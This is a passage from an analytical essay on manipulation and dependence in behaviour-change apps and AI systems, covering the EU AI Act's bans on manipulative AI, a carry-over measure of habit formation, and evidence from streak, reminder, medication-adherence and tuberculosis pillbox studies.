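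Critics object that nudging assumes people choose badly. Specker Sullivan and Reiner cite Mitchell's point that this is one of its key premises. They see in it the same mistrust behind older kinds of paternalism, as when a doctor hides a diagnosis. They add that a nudge makes one good choice more likely without making the person better at choosing. They don't conclude that nudges are always wrong.

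The cash-machine argument applies to only part of what apps do. A pill app has to list its buttons in some order, so its designer may as well choose one that prevents mistakes. But nobody has to send a patient notifications, let alone time them using a record of when that patient tends to give in. Sax adds that a building's stairs stay where the designer puts them, whereas a company can keep adjusting an app as it learns how people respond.

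Specker Sullivan and Reiner compare two apps that help people do what they already want. If a user wants to meditate for ten minutes a day, Goals, a feature of Google's calendar, books the sessions into her free slots. Moment tracks how often and how long she uses her phone and sends her the figures. They consider Goals acceptable but prefer Moment, because its figures may lead her to reflect on her habits, while Goals doesn't prompt her to ask why her life has no room for meditation. They call Moment's approach maternalism, meaning influence that benefits a person and supports her ability to decide for herself, as a good teacher's does. They note that whether Moment has this effect is an empirical question.

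People accept this kind of influence from a teacher because they have come to trust her over a long time. Specker Sullivan and Reiner think users should demand much more before trusting an app, since its maker has access to their habits and strong financial reasons to use that access for something else. People also don't want to reflect on everything. A patient with five daily pills may be happy to let an app remember them so she can think about other things.

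### One nudge, two interests

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the results of a workshop that brought 30 experts to Valencia in March 2026. In one of their examples, an AI agent prompts someone to stand up. This may well support her interests if the agent does so because her vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's requirements about how its customers behave. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that current frameworks do not provide a reliable way to tell such cases apart.

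The usual test for a nudge doesn't distinguish the two versions, because the woman is free to stay in her chair in both. Jacobs's conditions do better at telling them apart, because she may share the goal of moving more but hasn't adopted the goal of complying with her insurer, and may not know the insurer is involved. On Sax's account, the insurer's interest doesn't by itself make the prompt manipulative. The insurer may even want her to be healthy, since healthy customers claim less, but it would serve her interests only as long as that was profitable. The prompt becomes manipulative if it also exploits something like her anxiety about her heart while appearing to be medical advice.

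Suppose instead that the prompt openly states that her insurer wants three more standing hours today and will raise her premium by €20 a month if she misses the target. Hardly anyone would call this manipulation, but she has less freedom than when the prompt was misleading. How much of a burden €20 is depends on her income, and for a poor customer the honest prompt may be closer to coercion.

An outsider could often find out whether a system serves the customer's health or the insurer's interests by looking at days when the two call for different prompts. Suppose an insurer's system prompts a customer to stand, and the insurer gives her credit for each hour in which she stands for at least a minute, up to 12 hours a day. On a day when she has a sprained ankle and 11 credited hours, a system designed for her health would leave her alone, while one designed for the insurer would prompt her.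 On a day when she reached 12 hours by early evening and then sat for three hours, the health system might prompt her, but there would be no reason for the insurer's system to do so. An outsider could therefore learn more from a few months of logs than from the company's statements about its motives. If the two interests never diverge, the logs can't be used to tell which one the system serves, but the customer loses little for the time being, though the insurer could change its rule later.

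### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission interprets the bans narrowly in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), partly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

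Article 5(1)(a) concerns the method of influence. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to one they would not otherwise have taken.
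- The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm as a fifth condition.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly for anyone to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. The European Commission holds that a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation, because a system may learn it from its training data or from the feedback it receives. The ban can therefore cover the health service's frightening messages, where it was hard to identify a manipulator using Sax's account. As in Sax's account, the influence does not have to be hidden. Recital 29, part of the Act's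 explanatory preamble, extends the ban to cases where people are aware of the influence but cannot resist it.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability or particular social or economic position. The ban again requires material distortion and significant harm, but nobody has to show that the system impaired an informed decision. It covers no other vulnerabilities, such as loneliness, although the European Commission says that exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

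Lawful persuasion falls outside the first ban. The European Commission describes it as influence that is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. An app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if users know about them and freely consent. But a shop that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them.

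Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment for a mental illness or physical rehabilitation. According to the European Commission, the treatment must follow the applicable law and medical standards, and the patient or her legal representative must explicitly consent. This protection is reasonable when a patient chooses the treatment with her doctor, but it is more worrying in a psychiatric ward or a care home, where people may agree because they fear losing care, and where many residents belong to the groups that Article 5(1)(b) is meant to protect. The Commission's explanation mentions no duty to show that a less intrusive method would have failed.

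### What counts as significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission lists factors to consider, including how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects build up. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not serious enough. A well-being chatbot would fall under the ban if it exploited users' vulnerabilities to push them into excessive exercise that could foreseeably cause a heart attack, even if the provider never intended this.

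Another of the European Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This is surprising for a law meant to protect people's autonomy, since bypassing someone's awareness is one of the clearest cases of a bad method. In effect, Article 5(1)(a) protects people's judgement only when interfering with it is likely to harm them in some other way.

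The same condition decides the case of a habit app that harms nobody but mainly serves its owner. A hypothetical app teaches one new word each morning, shows an advertisement and displays the user's daily streak. Its program has learned which users hate to break a streak and when they are most likely to give in. One user spends four minutes a day on it and remembers few of the words, but she is not distressed and has paid nothing.

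The app is on the market, and exploiting her dislike of breaking a run could well count as a manipulative technique. Whether it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision is debatable, because she can see the run and think about it but doesn't know how the program times its prompts. The case fails on harm, because four minutes a day comes to about 24 hours a year, which wastes her time but hardly injures her. Ten million users like her would lose about ten million days a year, but the European Commission requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case, so a regulator could not rely on the total alone. Article 5(1)(b) has the same harm condition, so the app escapes both bans. It may still be a case of capture, since the pattern mainly serves the owner and she might not endorse it if she knew about the timing.

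Other European laws might apply. Consumer law bans unfair commercial practices even when they cause no significant harm, so it could cover the prompts if they were likely to make an average consumer renew a subscription she would otherwise have cancelled. Sax suggests that consumer law could also be the basis for a duty of care. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and that European regulators count manipulative design as a breach when it leads people to make decisions that weaken their privacy. The Digital Services Act also prohibits manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, and an app that people use alone may not count as one. All these laws are hardest to apply to an app that takes only a little time and attention, without selling anything or misusing data.

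The insurer's prompt would usually fall outside the AI Act as well, because standing up is harmless for most people. The financial effect might matter more. The European Commission mentions a possible significant financial burden when insurance prices exploit customers' economic situation and people with lower incomes pay more for the same cover.

### Five tests

The AI Act leaves out much harmless but self-serving influence, so a designer or regulator who wants to identify it needs other tests. The accounts above suggest five.

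One test is whether the user has endorsed the goal. The insurer's hidden prompt fails this test, because the woman agreed to look after her health, not to satisfy her insurer. But a provider can stretch a vague goal to cover nearly anything. On its website, quoted by Sax, Fitbit says fitness is "not just about gym time. It's all the time." Someone who has agreed to become healthier on those terms has set almost no limits. A precise goal does not always help either, since Elisa's is part of her illness.

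Another test is whose interest prevails when the user's and the provider's conflict. This is better than asking whether the provider makes a profit, since plenty of useful things are profitable. Its main weakness is that a selfless provider always passes. A charity that only wants people to stop smoking could run the subliminal chatbot, and the people using it could still reasonably resent this.

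An influence passes the test of bearable disclosure if the user would still accept it after the provider had told her plainly what it was doing and why. The company behind the word app may be unable to explain why its program chose 9.40 on a Tuesday, but it could disclose that the program is rewarded for sending whatever gets her to open the app. However, accepting an influence does not prove that the user is choosing freely. Sax's former Headspace employee needs no disclosure and gives in anyway. Other users may accept the influence only because every competing app works the same way.

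An exit is easy if a user can stop without a penalty and without the app working to bring her back. But leaving can be hard for good reasons. Miriam would struggle without her GlowCap because it works, and the runner who asked for help on wet mornings wanted quitting to be harder. The test therefore has to count only the obstacles that the provider added for its own benefit, not the loss of useful help or the obstacles the user asked for. Switching the system off for a while may help to tell these apart.

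Finally, a system with a narrow scope influences only the behaviour that the user asked for help with. She can then use the rest of her life, which the system does not influence, to judge the result, as the man on the stairs could. But the influence of a good teacher or nurse is rarely so narrow, and Specker Sullivan and Reiner prefer Moment to Goals because Moment may lead a user to think about more than the task. Many narrow apps can also have a broad influence together. One woman's 24 routines took up six hours of her day, though each would have passed this test.

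## Habit or dependence on the app

A user can depend on an app even if it is easy to delete. Suppose two patients each take 90% of their tablets while a medication app buzzes at eight every morning. One now takes hers when she finishes breakfast and hardly notices the buzz, so she has a habit tied to a cue in her own life. The other takes hers because of the buzz. She has a dependence, meaning that the behaviour continues only while the app keeps prompting her.

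The two patients' records look the same, and an observer would find both equally easy to predict. Asking how automatic the action feels may not distinguish them either, since the second patient may also reach for her tablet without thinking. In that case she has a habit too, but its cue is the app's buzz, which she will lose if she loses the app.

### Switching it off

If the app stops, the first patient still has breakfast every morning and the second has nothing to set her off. The part of a behaviour change that remains after the system is switched off is called carry-over, and a simple way to measure it is

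carry-over = (after − before) / (during − before)

Suppose both patients took 50% of their tablets before they had the app and 90% while they used it. A month after it stops, the first takes 85% and the second 55%. The first has kept 35 of the 40 percentage points gained, a carry-over of 0.88, and the second has kept 5, a carry-over of 0.13. Carry-over is 1 if the whole change lasts, 0 if the patient returns to her starting rate, and negative if she falls below it. If the second patient fell to 40%, perhaps because she had got out of practice at remembering, her carry-over would be −0.25.

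People also change for reasons unrelated to the app, so a comparison group helps. If similar patients without the app went from 50% to 60% over the same months, 60% is a better baseline. The first patient's carry-over is then 25/30, or 0.83, and the second patient's is −5/30, or −0.17. The second patient seemed to have kept a little of the benefit when the baseline was 50%, but she may have ended up worse off than if she had never used the app.

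The result depends on how long after removal it is measured. It is also unreliable when the app changed little, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. And it doesn't show why a behaviour lasted, which matters for the evidence below.

### Reminders and daily events

Stawarz, Cox and Blandford (2015), in *Beyond self-tracking and reminders*, compared different cues and rewards in a four-week study. Relying on reminders helped people repeat a behaviour but hindered it from becoming automatic. Cues from daily events made it more automatic, and positive reinforcement had no useful effect. They also reviewed 115 habit apps and found that these concentrated on reminders and self-tracking but did not support event-based cues.

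The study lasted only four weeks, whereas Lally and colleagues estimated that a habit takes a median of 66 days to form, so it may have missed habits that develop more slowly with reminders. A review of features also can't show how people use them. For example, someone can set a reminder for the end of breakfast and gradually stop needing it.

A cue can also be a time of day. In the comparison of clock times and routines mentioned earlier, Keller (2021) found both similarly effective for forming a nutrition habit, which took a median of 59 days among people who succeeded. This is compatible with the result on reminders, because a time of day recurs whether or not the person still uses the app. It seems to matter whether the person learns to respond to a cue that doesn't depend on the app.

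More direct evidence of dependence comes from *Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword* (Nobbe, Breitwieser and colleagues, 2024), which followed 85 German pupils aged 10 to 12 who used a vocabulary app for 36 days. One group got reminders on about 16 of those days and the other got none. The pupils with reminders studied on 69% of the days when they got one and 60% of the days when they didn't. The pupils who never got reminders studied on 71% of days. The reminders had apparently not added any studying, and the pupils who got them studied less than the other group on days without one. Data from the reminder group alone would have made the reminders look effective.

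The difference on days without reminders was only just statistically significant, and the evidence that it grew over time was weaker still. The pupils also knew that more reminders might come, so some may have waited for the next one. Losing reminders for good might instead have led them to find a cue of their own.

*Using Personalized Anchors to Establish Routine Meditation Practice With a Mobile App* (Stecher, 2021) tracked use of the meditation app Calm during eight weeks of reminders and for eight weeks after they ended. The participants were subscribers who had not been using the app. One group had to meditate after finishing in the bathroom each morning, another chose its own daily routine as an anchor, and a control group had no anchor. Use fell in all three groups while the reminders were still running. After they ended, it declined more slowly in the group with the bathroom anchor,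 although Stecher had expected the self-chosen anchors to do best. People who had stuck to their anchor most often also kept up their use best, but they may have been more disciplined to begin with.

### Streaks

Renfree, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Kick the Habit*, interviewed 16 current or former users of Lift, an app for building habits. Most said it had helped them change some of their behaviour, and they named its most effective features as reminders and streaks, which count the days in a row that someone has done something. One user had prayed daily for about 340 days and said the streak was a large part of the motivation.

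All 16 had also stopped using Lift, for a while or for good, often because of a new job, a move or a stressful period. Several dropped the behaviours as well. Renfree and colleagues concluded that the app had made people dependent on it instead of building automatic habits. Reminders tie the action to a prompt from the app. A streak keeps the person's attention on maintaining an unbroken run, so she may never start to act automatically, and she loses her reason to continue when the run ends.

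The interviews can't establish this by themselves. They cover only 16 people and one app, and a new baby can make someone stop both doing press-ups and using the app to count them. Sometimes the behaviour faltered first, as with one user who avoided Lift because he didn't want to face that he was failing. The most successful behaviours were small and specific, and people had often attached them to an existing routine such as brushing their teeth, which fits the findings of Stawarz and colleagues.

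GitHub, a site where programmers share code, provided a much larger test in May 2016, when it removed the streak counters from users' profiles without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) examined the records of 433,138 developers. Of the streaks of at least two weeks that began in early 2016, 4.4% lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Developers also did slightly less of their work at weekends after the change.

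The counter had mainly supported regularity. In streaks of 60 days or more, developers had made just one contribution on 36% of days, and this fell to 32% after the change. Some of them had evidently been doing the minimum to keep their streaks going. Removing the counter made developers harder to predict, but it isn't obvious that anyone lost much.

Some developers had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many stopped when the counters disappeared. Others reached 100 days without them, but a large share of them then stopped before day 105. People acting out of habit would have had no special reason to stop there, so even a streak of 100 days is poor evidence of a habit. But developers with streaks of more than 200 days did not change their behaviour straight after the removal. Perhaps coding every day had become a habit for them, or they were keeping count themselves.

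### When the behaviour lasts

People can also keep up a behaviour after support stops. Fang, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Habit Formation in Pre-Meal Photo Capture*, recruited 54 people who wanted to make a habit of photographing their main meals before eating. Each received one of three kinds of help: reminders, a display of their own past successes, or a person or chatbot to share photos with. The help ran for two weeks, stopped for one week and then resumed for two.

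Participants photographed 63.8% of meals in time during the first phase, when they had the help, 66.3% without it and 65.1% once it was back. Before the study, they had estimated their own rate at roughly a third. Their rate was about 31 percentage points above that baseline in the first phase and about 33 points above it in the week without help, so the carry-over was slightly more than 1.

Participants reported that the action had become more automatic, but during the week without help, 32 of the 54 were consciously reminding themselves. One set her own alarms and put the task in her schedule. A carry-over of 1 can therefore come from habit, effort, or a replacement for the app. The difference may not matter much for capture, since an alarm that a person sets herself serves her and she can turn it off. It matters more for how long the behaviour will last, because people tend to stop making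 the effort in busy weeks.

A week is also a short absence, and the app's camera and photo archive stayed available throughout. Three weeks after the study ended, Fang and colleagues sent participants an unannounced questionnaire. Among those who had completed all five weeks, the rate had fallen only from 66.2% to 62.0%. It had fallen by 7 points in the reminder group and 11 in the sharing group, and risen by nearly 6 in the group that looked back at past successes. The groups were small and not assigned purely at random, so these differences are tentative and need follow-up. All the participants were also keen to form the habit, and every group had some support.

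Larger studies have looked at walking. Carrot Rewards, a Canadian app, paid users 4 cents a day in loyalty points for reaching a step goal. In December 2018 it ended these payments in Ontario but kept them in two other provinces. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* (Spilsbury, Wilk and colleagues, 2023) found that daily steps then fell by 198 more in Ontario than in British Columbia, and by 274 more than in Newfoundland and Labrador. An earlier study had put the app's initial benefit at 885 steps a day. On these figures the carry-over, or the share of the benefit that remained, was about 0.7 to 0.8, which is high. However, Ontario's users kept the app, their goals and a smaller weekly team reward, and the follow-up covered only eight weeks. The result shows that most of the payments were unnecessary by then, but it doesn't show that people would have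 kept walking as much without the app.

*Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* tested a game with social support and money at stake among American veterans who had obesity or overweight. The game added about 1,200 steps a day while it ran. After it ended, the difference was 564 steps a day, or 47% of the original gain, but this was not significantly different from zero, so the veterans may have kept none of the gain.

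The most recent summary is no more conclusive. Zeng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity*, pooled randomised trials of digital programmes that ran with little or no human help. The average benefit was 0.14 standard deviations when the programmes ended and 0.13 at the longest follow-up. The ratio of the two, 0.93, is a poor estimate of carry-over because the averages come from different sets of trials, the later one could be zero, and many trials did not report whether participants had lost access to the apps and trackers.

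There is even less evidence on AI systems. According to *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, only five of 33 studies checked for effects after the programme had ended. Improvements in smoking behaviour lasted, but two trials found no consistent reduction in stress.

### Using the app and doing the thing

Many evaluations, including the Calm trial, count how often people open an app, which is easier to log than what they do without it. A subscriber who learned to meditate in silence after brushing her teeth would have counted as someone who gave up, though she was a clear success. In *The Impact of a Health Coaching App on the Subjective Well-Being*, one participant reported now meditating without the app out of habit.

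The opposite mistake is to treat falling use as proof that people no longer need an app. In *GamblingLess*, a study of an app for people trying to control their gambling, only 13% of 192 participants opened it in the six months after its notifications ended. Some of the others may have no longer needed it, while some may have gone back to gambling, and the usage figure is consistent with both. Bolpagni, Piffer and colleagues (2026), in *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, tested their own stress chatbot on themselves for four weeks. Their voluntary use fell sharply in the last week, when the scheduled prompts stopped. They had often preferred their existing ways of coping to the chatbot's exercises, so they still had ways to manage stress without it.

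People can also form a real habit of using the device. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Habit Formation in Wearable Activity Tracker Use Among Older Adults*, interviewed 20 people who had worn activity trackers for more than six months. One advised keeping the tracker in the same place every night and putting it on first thing in the morning. The cue for this habit is part of the person's own routine, but the action is putting on a tracker. Another participant walked around during the interview because he was short of his steps for the day. His walking may well have depended on the count, even if he put the tracker on automatically.

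People often use an app too little to develop either a habit or a dependence. In *The Usage Effects, Effect Modifiers, and Experiences of a Web-Based App*, people used a habit app on a median of 5.5 days in three months.

### Glasses and insulin pumps

If dependence alone were objectionable, glasses and insulin pumps would be worse than any habit app. A person who takes off her glasses sees as badly as she did before she got them. They will never have any carry-over, yet nobody objects to her relying on them. An insulin pump creates a more serious dependence, since a patient with type 1 diabetes who loses it and has no other source of insulin can die.

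The insulin pump and the glasses meet needs that they did not create or worsen. A reminder app that lowered people's ability to remember, by contrast, would increase the need for reminders. A negative carry-over is therefore more worrying than a carry-over of zero. The German pupils' results are slight evidence, though far from proof, that reminders can have such an effect.

Three further facts help to decide whether a dependence is objectionable. One is how hard it is to stop using a product or switch to another. Someone with a glasses prescription can buy her next pair from a different shop. Someone with an insulin pump can't safely stop taking insulin, but she can return to injections or switch to another make of pump. If the manufacturer made switching difficult by locking her treatment records into its own software, it would be adding a burden that her illness doesn't impose. A habit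 app does the same if it doesn't let users export their history.

Who benefits from continued use also matters. Insulin pump makers earn money for as long as patients need supplies, but patients get insulin every day they use the pump. The user with the long streak may get very little from the app on day 341 that she would not have had without it, while the company gets another visit.

It also matters whether anyone told her that she might keep needing the app. Patients know that a pump does not cure diabetes, but people who download something called a habit app may reasonably expect to need it less over time. If the provider knows that most users relapse when the reminders stop, it should tell them at the start. Some would still want the app, and could set a spare alarm or ask a relative to back it up. They might need that backup because the operator can also shut the app down, as happened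 with Carrot Rewards, whose users had no say in the matter. *Commercial app use linked with sustained physical activity in two Canadian provinces* mentions that it closed in June 2019 for lack of funding.

An app can remain available without nagging people. At the end of the study by Fang and colleagues, 26 participants said they felt reassured that the help was there even though they seldom used it. A reminder that comes only when the user has missed her usual time would give her that reassurance and leave breakfast as her everyday cue.

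### What daily use pays for

A company that earns money from continued use has a reason not to build an app that users can stop using once they have formed the habit. If a subscription costs €6 a month, a user who forms a lasting habit in four months and then cancels pays €24, while one who depends on the reminders and stays for two years pays €144. Advertising creates a similar problem, because someone who takes her medication after breakfast without looking at her phone sees no advertisements.

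As with feeds, nobody at the company has to intend this. It is enough to keep whichever design has more active users after six months. A design that teaches people to open the app after breakfast would also survive that selection, and the habit would be formed for the company's benefit.

This reasoning assumes that dependent users stay, and Renfree's interviews suggest that many don't. If they gave up after three months on average, they would bring in only €18 each, less than the users who formed a habit. Satisfied former users may also recommend the app to friends. But a company that is losing dependent users could try to keep them by adding a streak, or a warning that the streak is about to end. This is quicker than helping people find a cue in their own day, and the results show up in the usage figures within weeks.

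Paying a provider for carry-over would make it want customers to outgrow the app. A health insurer might, for example, pay €60 for each customer who still walks daily three months after the prompts stop. The provider would also want to recruit people likely to keep walking anyway, so the insurer would need a comparison group. The same contract would be a mistake for Miriam, the 88-year-old with the flashing pill bottle. Her memory may not improve, and the provider would be paid to take away a light that she still needs.

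## Medication adherence

Medication is probably the clearest case in which a system can legitimately make someone more predictable. The patient and her clinician have usually agreed on the goal before any software is involved, and many drugs work properly only when people take them regularly. Tuberculosis patients, for example, typically take pills every day for six months, and those who miss too many risk a relapse, death or a strain that resists the usual drugs. Miriam and her doctor both want her to take her medicine, but she forgets. Her flashing bottle cap would raise few objections if it sent no reports to her family.

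The case is this clear only if the system gets people to take more of their prescribed pills, the extra doses improve their health, and they still want the treatment. Trials have found stronger evidence that these systems increase pill-taking than that they improve health, and the devices are poor at detecting when someone no longer wants the treatment.

### Sixty patients and a daily text

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports on the REINFORCE trial, which tested whether a learning program could get people to take more of their pills. The 60 patients, at a Boston hospital, had type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled blood sugar, and were prescribed one to three daily oral drugs. They kept each drug in an electronic bottle that logged when they took it. For six months, 29 of them received a daily text chosen by the program.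 The other 31 received only an introductory text and occasional requests to connect their bottles.

Each day the program decided how to set five features of the message:

- Its framing, which could be neutral, stress the benefits of taking the drug or stress the harm of not taking it.
- Whether it told the patient on how many days she had taken her medication in the past week.
- Whether it mentioned her loved ones.
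- Whether it was a reminder or gave information.
- Whether it asked her a question to reflect on.

It then picked at random from the matching prewritten messages. Its reward was the share of the day's doses that the patient took, from 0 to 1.

Patients who got the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, and those who didn't took 67.7%, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start raised the estimated gain to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).

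The adjustment doubled the estimated effect. The researchers had reason to adjust, because more patients in the text group took several drugs and fewer had the top score for taking their medication automatically (17%, against 32% in the other group). But with about 30 people in each group, the result depends heavily on how they adjusted. Adherence also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 points in each group. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to 22 points for the unadjusted difference, so the evidence that the texts worked is fairly weak.

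The texts seemed to help most when patients' blood sugar was only moderately high. The gain for these patients is 36.6 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 33.6 in its main text. Both figures are hard to believe, because either would bring the text group's adherence above 100% if the comparable control patients had the control group's average adherence of 67.7%. Those control patients may have had unusually low adherence, and the researchers treat the subgroup results as exploratory. A clinic should not use either figure to decide whom to text.

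The trial also can't show what the learning added, because the control group got no daily messages. A fixed text saying "Please take your tablets" might have worked just as well. The researchers left out a group with generic messages partly to give the program the best chance of showing an effect. They mention an earlier trial, with only 27 patients, in which texts chosen by reinforcement learning increased physical activity more than generic weekly texts did.

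The texts continued throughout the six months, so the trial does not show whether patients would have kept up their adherence without them. The paper also does not report whether their blood sugar improved.

### A better forecast or a different patient

The researchers also tracked how well the program's model accounted for patients' behaviour. They used a version of R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains:

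R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared deviations from the average)

R-squared is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average and 1 for a model that makes no errors. The researchers used adjusted R-squared, which subtracts something for each extra predictor because even useless predictors improve the fit. In REINFORCE, it measured how much of the variation in daily adherence the five message features explained. It rose during the trial and was consistently above 0.40 by the end. The researchers conclude that the program had learned to send more effective messages.

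Another possibility is that the patients changed. Someone who ignored the texts in her first month might later have started taking her pill whenever she got a text about how regularly she had been taking it. Her behaviour would then follow the messages more closely, so a model would explain more of it even if the model had learned nothing new.

The message features may also have predicted adherence without causing it. Patients took 90.7% of their doses on days when the text reported their recent record, and about 76% on days when it mentioned loved ones or used positive framing. If the program mostly sent texts about recent records to people who already took their pills, those texts would predict adherence even if they had no effect on it.

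The group of patients changed over time. Patients joined between February and July 2021, and the published R² figures run to 19 December. By then, anyone who had joined before mid-June had finished. The figures for some days may be based on as few as five patients.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by saving the program's early model and testing it on each patient's first and last months. If the early model predicted the last month much better than the first, the patients probably changed. If a later model predicted both months equally well and the early model predicted both badly, the program learned and the patients were equally predictable throughout. The difference matters because patients who changed might have come to depend on the texts.

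The program at first favoured messages about the harm of missing pills, then shifted towards neutral or positive ones. The shift is reassuring, but the program's reward did not require it.

### Tuberculosis pillboxes

Much larger trials have tested devices for people with tuberculosis. These devices use simpler software than REINFORCE did, but the trials measured health as well as behaviour. Health workers have traditionally watched patients swallow their pills, a practice called directly observed therapy. This takes a lot of time for patients and health workers, so health services have looked for alternatives.

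*Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) tested a pillbox that sounded an alarm each morning and logged every opening. Doctors reviewed the log with the patient once a month. Patients in the control group had the same box with its alarm off, and their doctors couldn't see the log. The researchers randomised 24 counties or districts rather than individual patients, and analysed results for 2,686 patients.

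The alarms and reviews had a large effect on behaviour. Patients who had them failed to open the box on 11% of treatment days, compared with 27% in the control group. Over about 160 days, that is 16 missed doses instead of 42.

Although behaviour changed, health outcomes did not improve. In each group, 16% of patients died, stopped treatment, had treatment that failed, needed drugs for resistant tuberculosis or had the disease return within 18 months. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.40, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

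KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation's *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025) summarises trials published in *The Lancet*, with 25,606 participants in four more countries. Some patients had a smart pillbox, and others had medication labels with a code that they texted to a free number when they took a dose. Staff could follow both kinds of record in real time and respond with anything from a reminder to a home visit. The comparison group received standard care, typically direct observation. These patients had no device to log their doses, so the trials compared health outcomes rather than adherence.

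The table gives odds ratios for a poor outcome, meaning death, failed treatment, loss to follow-up or a switch to drugs for resistant tuberculosis. A ratio above 1 means that patients with the devices were more likely to have a poor outcome.

| Country | Odds ratio for a poor outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.78 |
| Tanzania | 1.49 | 0.99 to 2.23 |
| South Africa | 1.19 | 0.88 to 1.60 |
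| Ukraine | 1.15 | 0.83 to 1.59 |

None of these four differences is statistically significant, but all favour standard care. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined odds ratio of about 1.22, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.46. This rough estimate ignores differences in how the countries care for patients, so it is only weak evidence of harm. Even so, it makes it hard to claim that the devices are as good as standard care. Another trial, in 78 Ethiopian health facilities, found that neither pillboxes nor labels reduced poor outcomes.

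Reviews that include smaller trials are a little more favourable. *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes* (Mohamed, Zary and colleagues, 2025) covered 76 tuberculosis studies. In the randomised trials, the odds of successful treatment were 1.14 times as high with digital technologies (interval 0.99 to 1.30), but the researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. *Comparative Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in Tuberculosis Treatment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues) compared different technologies. Pillboxes with reminders significantly improved adherence, but only video observation, in which a health worker remotely watches the patient take each dose, significantly improved treatment success.

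### When regular doses don't improve health

Liu and colleagues consider several reasons why the Chinese patients opened their boxes more regularly without getting better results. One is that the control group may already have taken enough pills. If so, most of the 26 extra doses made no difference to whether patients recovered. Within each group, patients who missed more doses did have worse outcomes, but they may also have been sicker or poorer.

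Another possibility is that opening the box is a poor measure of taking the pills. *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence* (Zary, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 studies that checked devices against a pill count, a urine test or another standard. Pillboxes correctly identified between 25% and 99% of adherent patients or doses, and between 69% and 100% of non-adherent ones. Blister packs with hidden phone numbers, which patients call after each dose, did worse. They identified at best 61% of the people whose urine tests suggested they had not taken their drugs, and in some studies none.

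These errors can overcount or undercount the doses taken. A patient can open the box without taking the pill, or take out three days' pills at once and leave the box shut for the next two days. In an earlier trial, however, the Chinese researchers found that box openings agreed well with urine tests, so measurement error may not explain much of their result.

Errors matter more once staff act on the records. Suppose patients take 900 of 1,000 doses, and a pillbox correctly logs 90% of the doses they take and 80% of those they miss. It would flag 80 missed doses, but it would also flag 90 doses that patients took. If staff phoned about each flagged dose, more than half of the calls would go to people who had taken their pills.

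The third explanation is that the clinics didn't act on what they learned. In the Chinese trial, 196 patients missed enough doses to qualify for more frequent visits from local doctors. Clinics reported providing this extra care to most of them, but the number of visits did not go up. Another 100 qualified for direct observation, and only about half received it. By contrast, Liu and colleagues describe a Kenyan trial in which the research team texted and called patients who hadn't confirmed their doses. This follow-up reduced poor outcomes by 68%, entirely because fewer patients dropped out of treatment.

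If a device makes pill-taking regular but nobody's health improves, the main argument for monitoring is much weaker. Patients didn't agree to use the pillbox for the sake of a regular record of openings. Whether a clinic should still use the device depends on what it replaces. A box at home is far less intrusive than a daily trip to a clinic to swallow pills in front of a nurse, and many patients might reasonably prefer it even with no gain in health. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation also mentions savings and convenience as benefits. But in the trial in China, 68% of the control patients took their pills without any supervision. For people like them, the box adds monitoring, and the trial found no health benefit to justify it.

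The result isn't evidence against regular dosing in general. A tuberculosis patient who takes no drugs is in serious danger, and taking 70% of doses instead of none would surely matter more than taking 89% instead of 73%. A designer should therefore look for the point where extra regularity stops helping, rather than push every patient towards 100%.

### A pill with a sensor inside

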